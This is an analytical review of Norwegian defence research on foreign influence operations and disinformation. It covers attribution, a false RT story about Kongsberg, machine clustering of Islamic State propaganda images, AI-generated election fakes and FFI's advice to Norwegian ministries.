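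Sivertsen and colleagues describe attribution as difficult and sometimes impossible, because investigators who see only an account's public activity have little evidence of who runs it. A Norwegian who writes satire about immigration and a foreign agent posing as one can produce identical posts. Information such as who registered the account, who paid and where the person logged in would help tell them apart, but the platform holds most of it.

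A foreign sender isn't necessarily a state, either. In November 2026 the Norwegian fact-checking outlet Faktisk.no reported on 233 foreign-run Facebook pages, many of them Pakistani, that post about Norwegian politics. Bråthen (2026), in *Utenlandske Facebook-sider sprer innhold om norsk politikk*, found that the pages' posts drew nearly 80 per cent of the reactions in one Norwegian Facebook group. Posts about Islam, immigration and integration got the most reactions on average. A study limited to known Russian and Chinese accounts would miss such pages.

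The platforms also decide what researchers can collect. X changed its data interface in June 2023, so FFI's team turned to scraping after a legal assessment. Companies, moderators and users can delete or edit posts before anyone saves them, so another team might not be able to reproduce the results. In a review of election interference in 2023 and 2024, FFI reported that social media data was becoming harder to obtain.

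*Bølle og bestevenn* covers Facebook, X, Telegram and TikTok. Sivertsen and colleagues lacked the resources to include Instagram, YouTube, Reddit or WhatsApp, and they list this omission among the main threats to the validity of their results, along with the fixed list of accounts and the use of search terms.

For the 2021 election study, Sivertsen and others chose Facebook and Twitter partly because those platforms gave access to data. They argued that a foreign actor was unlikely to have a significant effect on the election without leaving traces there or on Norwegian websites. The argument was reasonable at the time but is weaker now, because the only coordinated network of fake accounts that the researchers found targeting the 2025 election was on TikTok. A study of Facebook and Twitter alone could easily have missed it.

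### A false story about Kongsberg

Following one story from site to site avoids some of these problems, because the researcher can look for copies wherever they appear. *When lies are spread as truths* (Sivertsen, 2025) traces a false report that the Russian state outlet RT published on 28 January 2025. According to RT, a Russian hacker had tricked an employee of the arms maker Kongsberg into giving up secret documents, which supposedly showed that Norway had secretly agreed to deliver ten new NASAMS air defence systems to Ukraine. The report had technical details and pictures to make it convincing, but no sources, no response from the accused and nothing a reader could verify.

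Sivertsen traced the story to the Telegram channel of the Russian outlet Mash. From there it spread through Russian state media to proxies and disinformation sites, mostly in Russian and English. The Pravda network, which includes pravdanocom, helped spread it, as did the Russian disinformation operation Storm-1516 and commercial networks that Russia uses to get around EU sanctions on its state media. Paperwall, a network of websites linked to China, also carried the story. Sivertsen counted 211 social media posts and 77 websites that repeated it, and put the number of views at 1.6 million or more.

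Sivertsen rated the story "high risk" using a method from EU DisinfoLab, an organisation that studies disinformation, but judged that it had probably done little direct damage to Kongsberg. The rating reflects wide reach and the potential to affect what people believe, and a story can have both without driving away a company's customers. Kongsberg commissioned the report, so its particular attention to the company's reputation is natural.

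Sivertsen was more concerned about repetition. If similar stories keep appearing, they could erode trust in Kongsberg among customers and authorities, and perhaps reduce support for Ukraine. They could also end up in search results or language models' answers. A channel with almost no readers could then be useful to its owner because its posts could still reach people through a chatbot. Sivertsen presents this as a risk, not something that has already happened with the Kongsberg story.

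### Sorting Islamic State's images

In the count of Russian and Chinese posts, machine learning translated text that people then searched and interpreted. FFI researchers Vidar Skretting, Mathias Bynke and Bernt Ivar Nødland gave it a larger role in a 2023 study of propaganda from the Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that once controlled about a third of both Iraq and Syria. According to FFI's *Propaganda images reveal how terrorists think*, they downloaded 30,000 images published between 2014 and 2022 from an IS bot on Telegram to study how the group's self-image had changed.

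They used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on a very large number of images and captions from the web. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture of apples and the words "image of apples" should get nearly the same numbers. A researcher can therefore write a set of categories and have CLIP place each image in the one that fits best. Every image has to go into one of the categories, even if none fits well. Bynke explains that with only a few categories, a man diving into a river could easily end up among the people praying.

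The researchers therefore grouped the images without predefined categories. They treated each embedding as a position on a map, and a clustering algorithm grouped the images that lay close together. The researchers set the number of groups. With two, the algorithm separated mostly military images from mostly civilian ones. They settled on 14 and named each group after looking at its contents. The groups include combat scenes, executions and killings, food, public works, and burning cigarette packets, a category few people would have thought to list in advance.

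The image groups showed that until 2018 IS presented itself both as an army and as a state with schools, courts and public works. From 2019 it appeared almost exclusively as a military movement. Nearly half of all the images came from 2015, when IS was at its height. Output reached a low in 2020 and then grew again. Most of the new images came from West and Central Africa. The images from these regions focus less on individual fighters and martyrs and are generally more brutal.

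Much of this matches what was already known. IS lost its last territory in Syria and Iraq in early 2019, so it no longer had a state to photograph. The match is a useful check on the method, but it also means that the sorting produced little new information. Skretting hopes the African images will help indicate where the group is heading, which would be a harder test. Propaganda shows what a group chooses to publish, and a fall in output can reflect the loss of photographers or channels as well as fighters.

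The algorithm also put some images in the wrong groups, and the researchers had to add ways to filter them out. FFI gives no error rate in its account of the study, so it is hard to know how far to trust the smaller groups. Skretting and Bynke recommend the method mainly for its speed and for collections whose contents nobody knows well, and Bynke thinks similar methods would also work for text, sound and video. Clustering social media posts could bring up subjects missing from a list of 441 search terms, although someone would still have to look through each group and decide what it meant.

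## AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes, and FFI's advice to the authorities

The kinds of AI models that help researchers translate and sort propaganda also help propagandists produce it. FFI's researchers expect AI to make influence operations cheaper and harder to recognise, although most of the cases they cite from 2023 and 2024 seem to have had little effect. But their main advice to the authorities, which they have given since 2021, is that the government should decide who detects foreign influence operations and responds to them.

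### What FFI expects AI to change

Paul Buvarp, who studies disinformation at FFI, thinks the most noticeable change is speed. Text, images and video used to take time to make and now take seconds, so a sender can publish far more. Language models also write without mistakes, which makes a foreign sender harder to spot. Buvarp explains this in *Slik endrer kunstig intelligens påvirkning på nett* (2026), a Forskning.no article that FFI produced and paid for.

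Few foreigners write good Norwegian, which makes it harder to run influence operations in Norway from abroad. In *Valgpåvirkning i 2023 og 2024*, a review of published reports on election interference, Buvarp and Sivertsen (2025) expected AI to lower this barrier by making translations more convincing in both language and cultural detail. That is plausible, but fluent text can only influence people who read it, and the most active Russian Telegram channel in Norwegian averaged 1.2 views per post.

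Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, Buvarp's colleague, calls AI a force multiplier. In Forskning.no's *Vi kan rett og slett ikke vite hva som er ekte* ("We simply cannot know what is real"), he warns that the mere existence of good AI fakes makes people lose trust in everything they see on a screen, even if they never fall for a fake. A politician could then dismiss a genuine recording as fake. This loss of trust is the hardest of the predicted changes to test, because trust in online material can fall for many other reasons.

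### The cases from 2023 and 2024

In January 2025, Buvarp and Sivertsen judged that the people running influence operations had used generative AI but not mastered it. They relied on reports from companies such as Microsoft and Recorded Future, from government agencies and from the press, and acknowledged that many of these reports don't fully disclose their methods or data.

Buvarp and Sivertsen's best-known example is from Slovakia. In the last days before the 2023 parliamentary election, an AI-generated recording spread in which the leader of a liberal opposition party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. A rule against election coverage just before polling day made it hard for the media to correct the claim. Buvarp and Sivertsen do not estimate how many votes the recording changed. This would be hard to do, because Slovak social media carried more than 365,000 other posts with disinformation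 about the election in the preceding weeks.

Before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a Chinese operation known as Spamouflage published a fake recording of Terry Gou, a former candidate, endorsing another candidate. Spamouflage has thousands of fake accounts on more than 40 platforms, but Buvarp and Sivertsen found little sign that it had influenced the people it targeted.

In France, a Russian operation called CopyCop used language models to rewrite news articles with a pro-Russian slant. It published more than 19,000 of them on fake news sites, many criticising President Macron and French support for Ukraine. Other pro-Russian actors bought 275 political advertisements without labelling them as political, and these reached more than three million accounts in the EU before Facebook's owner, Meta, removed them. AI makes articles easier to write, but senders still need a way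 to reach people, and these advertisers used ordinary marketing methods.

More elaborate fakes targeted the 2024 Paris Olympics. A Russian group made a false documentary, *Olympics Has Fallen*, in which an AI imitation of Tom Cruise's voice criticised the leaders of the International Olympic Committee. It had a forged Netflix opening and invented praise from Western media. But the most-viewed fake in this case, with more than 25 million views, was a video of a supposed Hamas fighter threatening the Games. Such a video needs only an actor and a camera, and Buvarp and Sivertsen don't describe it as AI-generated.

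The most serious case in the study is Romania, which annulled the first round of its presidential election in December 2024. Declassified documents described cyberattacks on election systems and a Russian operation that used TikTok to promote a pro-Russian candidate. Buvarp and Sivertsen mention no AI-generated content in their account of the case. In the British election that year, experts saw less use of AI than they had expected.

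Buvarp and Sivertsen conclude that the great fear of AI before 2024 was perhaps premature rather than exaggerated. They may be right, but any year without a major AI-driven operation would fit that explanation. They also conclude that the threat of election interference is growing, mainly because the operations are becoming more complex and states are using them more strategically. Those reasons concern the senders, and Buvarp and Sivertsen rate the impact as small in all three of their case studies (the two French elections, the Olympics and Spamouflage). They add that quick action by the authorities and platforms probably helped to limit the impact in France, so a small impact doesn't prove that the operations were harmless.

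### Gradual changes in opinion

FFI is concerned about the cumulative effect of disinformation as well as single fakes. Sivertsen, Hellum and colleagues argued in *Hvordan gjøre samfunnet mer robust mot uønsket påvirkning i sosiale medier* (2021) that people who see through each piece of disinformation may still change their views gradually, without noticing, if enough of it reaches them through different channels over time.

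They thought this applied especially to subjects that arouse strong feelings, such as immigration and climate policy. They also warned that people who trust their own judgement too much may be easier to fool. Unknown actors had copied the Facebook pages for an army conference in 2020 and for the presentation of the Norwegian intelligence and security services' threat assessments for 2021. Many of the people who signed up for the fake events held key posts in defence, security and emergency preparedness.

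That case shows that experts can be deceived, but not that disinformation slowly changes what people think. The researchers asked for more knowledge of how disinformation can affect national security in the long term, so their claim about gradual change is best read as a hypothesis.

AI could make a long campaign of this kind cheaper to run. Buvarp and Sivertsen cite a report that Russian bots on TikTok used AI to write comments that fit the surrounding discussion. They don't say whether the comments changed anyone's views.

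### Advice to the Ministry of Justice

The Ministry of Justice commissioned the 2021 report to help public bodies recognise and deal with disinformation. The researchers compiled it from existing studies, news and official documents, and say it isn't original research. They start from the view that influence operations are very hard to stop directly, so Norway should try to limit their effects. To do this, they recommend ten measures and a national strategy with funded plans.

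FFI advises each ministry to look for weak points in its own sector, and the government to identify subjects an outsider could exploit, such as immigration, climate policy, Svalbard or NATO membership. It also recommends that civil servants and military staff practise handling disinformation. FFI was helping the university NTNU build a simulation of social media and online newspapers for such exercises.

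Sivertsen and colleagues also want better training for the public. They cite a survey in which only two in ten young people believed they could pick out fake news, and they describe Norwegians over 60 as the least critical users of social media. They point to Finland as evidence that training works, because it started a national programme in 2014 and ranked first among 35 European countries for resilience to disinformation. But they attribute Finland's rank to good education, a free press and high trust, so the ranking can't show that the programme made a difference.

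FFI could benefit from two of the other recommendations. The researchers want Norway to own the software that detects influence operations and the servers it runs on, and FFI had already built a demonstration version of such software. They also recommend continuous research, which FFI sells. There are good reasons for both recommendations. Most of the commercial tools FFI examined in 2020 seemed to have limited functions, restrictive terms or weak security, and a country might lose access to a foreign tool in a crisis.

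The most important advice was to decide who has overall responsibility for protecting Norway against such operations, and to set up a permanent body to coordinate the work across ministries. The government had taken some smaller steps. In 2020, a group led by the Ministry of Defence translated RESIST, a British guide to countering disinformation, and shared it with the ministries' communications staff. But two years after the report, Klepper and colleagues found that overall responsibility was still unsettled.

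### Advice on elections

The Ministry of Local Government received narrower advice. Before the 2021 elections, the government announced 13 measures against unwanted influence. One was a research project, which FFI and two consultancies won in an open tender. *Scenarioer for uønsket påvirkning i forbindelse med norske valg* (Bjørgul, Sivertsen and Sellevåg, 2022), written as part of that project, describes how someone might try to influence a Norwegian election in the years up to 2025.

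They used morphological analysis, a method for problems with too many possible combinations to consider one at a time. They described an influence operation by nine properties, among them the actor, the goal, the target group, the platform and the time horizon, and listed possible values for each. If every property had four values, there would be 4⁹, or 262,144, combinations. The researchers then removed combinations whose parts contradicted each other and sorted the rest into three classes by the actor's goal:

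- **Political upheaval**, for example getting Norway to leave the EEA agreement, which gives it access to the EU's single market.
- **Political change**, for example a government more willing to accommodate a foreign state.
- **Weaker trust in society**, for example trust in politicians or in the election itself.

The method makes it harder to overlook an unusual kind of operation, but the authorities can't use it to judge how likely each kind is. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of properties and values determines the result.

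Many of the scenarios concern politicians or political issues, which lie outside the election authorities' responsibility. Bjørgul and colleagues therefore conclude that other ministries, politicians and parties must take part in the defence. They give the election authorities two priorities: handling incidents in and around polling stations, and countering false information about how the election works. The second is much easier to justify than general monitoring of political debate, because the authorities know facts such as when the polls close and can correct false claims about them without judging anyone's opinion.

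The ministry followed up by paying for more research, including the review by Buvarp and Sivertsen. Their chapter on countermeasures mainly summarises international literature, and they warn that the proposals may not all suit Norway. The chapter covers support for local newspapers, better computer security for campaigns, closer monitoring before elections, quick sharing of warnings between countries, and fact-checking, which they say may correct people's view of a particular claim but seldom changes their behaviour.

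Buvarp and Sivertsen conclude from the case studies that authorities should prepare well before an election and warn people in advance about likely false stories. They should also think carefully before publicly denying a story, because a denial can draw attention to it. Buvarp and Sivertsen add that Norway's 2020 AI strategy needs updating and should take influence operations into account.

### Using AI to find disinformation

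Buvarp and Sivertsen also see AI as part of the defence. They write that it can "help strengthen fact-checking and quickly categorise false claims", as quoted in Science Norway's *Think twice, especially if something provokes strong emotions or seems extreme*. The literature they reviewed also recommends investing in algorithms that detect coordinated operations.

They report no precision or recall for any such tool, so it is hard to know how much one would help. Real cases are rare, so most alerts would probably be false, as in a security operations centre. Here, a false alert would cast suspicion on a citizen taking part in a debate.

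Signs of coordination are more useful than signs of AI-written text for detecting influence operations, because many Norwegians use language models to write honest posts. But operators can adapt to detection based on coordination too. In a technique called "invisible ink", fake accounts share only a link, so a detector has no text to compare.

The two researchers also tried language models in their work on the review. They found tools for locating and summarising sources useful. ChatGPT and Claude did well enough on simple tasks, but they couldn't produce good enough text from a large set of sources and weren't always reliable. Those tests are from 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since, but FFI's researchers still warned in November 2026 against fully trusting them.

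By 2026 Buvarp was also calling for rules on the use of AI-generated content, and Sivertsen for stronger regulation. Sivertsen also sees media with responsible editors as decisive. A foreign intelligence service is very unlikely to obey a Norwegian rule on AI content, so such rules would have to work mainly through the platforms, over which Norway alone has limited power. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give selected researchers access to data, but in January 2025 the act was not yet part of the EEA agreement, so Norwegian researchers couldn't use it to get that access.

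### A unit in the defence sector

FFI's most detailed proposal went to the Ministry of Defence, which had asked how the defence sector could set up its own defence against FIMI. Sivertsen and Buvarp (2024), in *Forsvar mot fremmedstatlige påvirkningsoperasjoner*, based their answer on earlier literature and on interviews in Sweden and Lithuania. They propose a unit with five tasks:

1. **Keep an overview** of what is happening on social media and of how it may affect people's attitudes. Other agencies already watch over networks and software.
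2. **Detect FIMI** that could affect Norwegian defence and security policy, even when the subject lies outside the defence sector.
3. **Develop possible responses** and advise the authorities. Others would often carry them out. NSM, for example, has a direct line to the platforms and could help to get fake accounts removed.
4. **Prevent harm** by finding weak points and making sure that the responsible bodies inform the public before a false story spreads.
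5. **Represent Norway** in international groups. When the researchers wrote, Norway was the only Nordic or Baltic country without a permanent representative at NATO's centre for strategic communications.

The unit would need people who can analyse risks and social media, investigate open sources, and plan strategic communication, information operations and psychological operations. Sivertsen and Buvarp don't say how many people it would need. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022 and serves the whole country, had 55 employees when they described it.

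The Swedish agency is the researchers' main model, but there is little evidence that it works. In its first year it held 18 courses, funded 15 research projects and ran a national campaign. The researchers admit that nobody can say with certainty how much this strengthened Swedes' resistance. They think its effect on actual influence operations is easier to describe, but their examples are also things the agency did: shared assessments, advice and agreed talking points. None of them shows that an operation failed as a result.

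The proposal's largest gap is its legal basis. The unit would have to collect, store and analyse data, some of it about Norwegians. The Intelligence Service has limited scope to map activity in Norwegian online groups, because its task is foreign threats. The Police Security Service (PST) was due to receive wider powers in September 2023 to investigate influence operations, but Sivertsen and Buvarp doubt that either service's rules would cover the new unit. They recommend a separate legal study and leave open whether Norway would need a new law.

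They finished the report in June 2023, and FFI published it in April 2024. The only step they record the ministry taking towards such a unit is commissioning the study, but they note that a government-appointed defence commission wanted Norway to be able to defend itself against such threats as soon as possible.

### The free-speech objection

A military body that follows public debate could make people afraid to take part in it. Critics had already called PST's new powers intrusive and likely to discourage open discussion. The objection is stronger for a unit in the defence sector, because much of the debate it would follow is about that sector.

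In an example Sivertsen and Buvarp use to explain prevention, a foreign state spreads the story that Norway is buying an expensive weapon to please the United States, that the weapon has no military use, and that the purchase will come at the expense of schools and hospitals. The researchers want the ministry and the Armed Forces to explain the purchase before such a story takes hold. There is little harm in that, but many Norwegians could make the same argument in good faith, and a unit that searched for the story would find their posts alongside any from fake accounts.

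The Lithuanian model raises a similar problem. Lithuania's defence ministry says it continuously gauges the mood of society and aims to increase people's will to defend the country and their support for the armed forces. Sivertsen and Buvarp don't propose that goal for Norway, but they present Lithuania as a useful example.

Their answer to the objection is partly legal. They write that it is fully possible to detect FIMI within Norwegian privacy law, including the EU's data protection rules. Later in the report, they say they have not studied the law thoroughly, which weakens this assurance.

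They also rely on openness. They say the unit should explain its mandate, its methods and how it protects privacy and free speech, and should publish its analyses and findings. It should not carry out intelligence work or appear to do so. Openness is a better answer, because outsiders could then check whether the unit was exposing foreign operations or merely unwelcome opinions. It would also be hard to maintain in a sector where so much is secret. One of their principles is that Norwegians should not *experience* the unit as surveillance of them, but good communication can change how people experience monitoring without changing what the unit collects.

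Sweden dealt with part of the problem by making its agency civilian and keeping it separate from the armed forces and intelligence services. Its instructions require it to protect free opinion, and it helps media companies only when they ask. FFI also recommends a national body that works across ministries, and Sivertsen and Buvarp assume it would grow out of the justice sector. They would start in the defence sector because of the threat to national security, and want the unit to be able to work with a larger body later. A civilian body would still have to read what Norwegians write, but it would have less of a stake in what they think of the Armed Forces.
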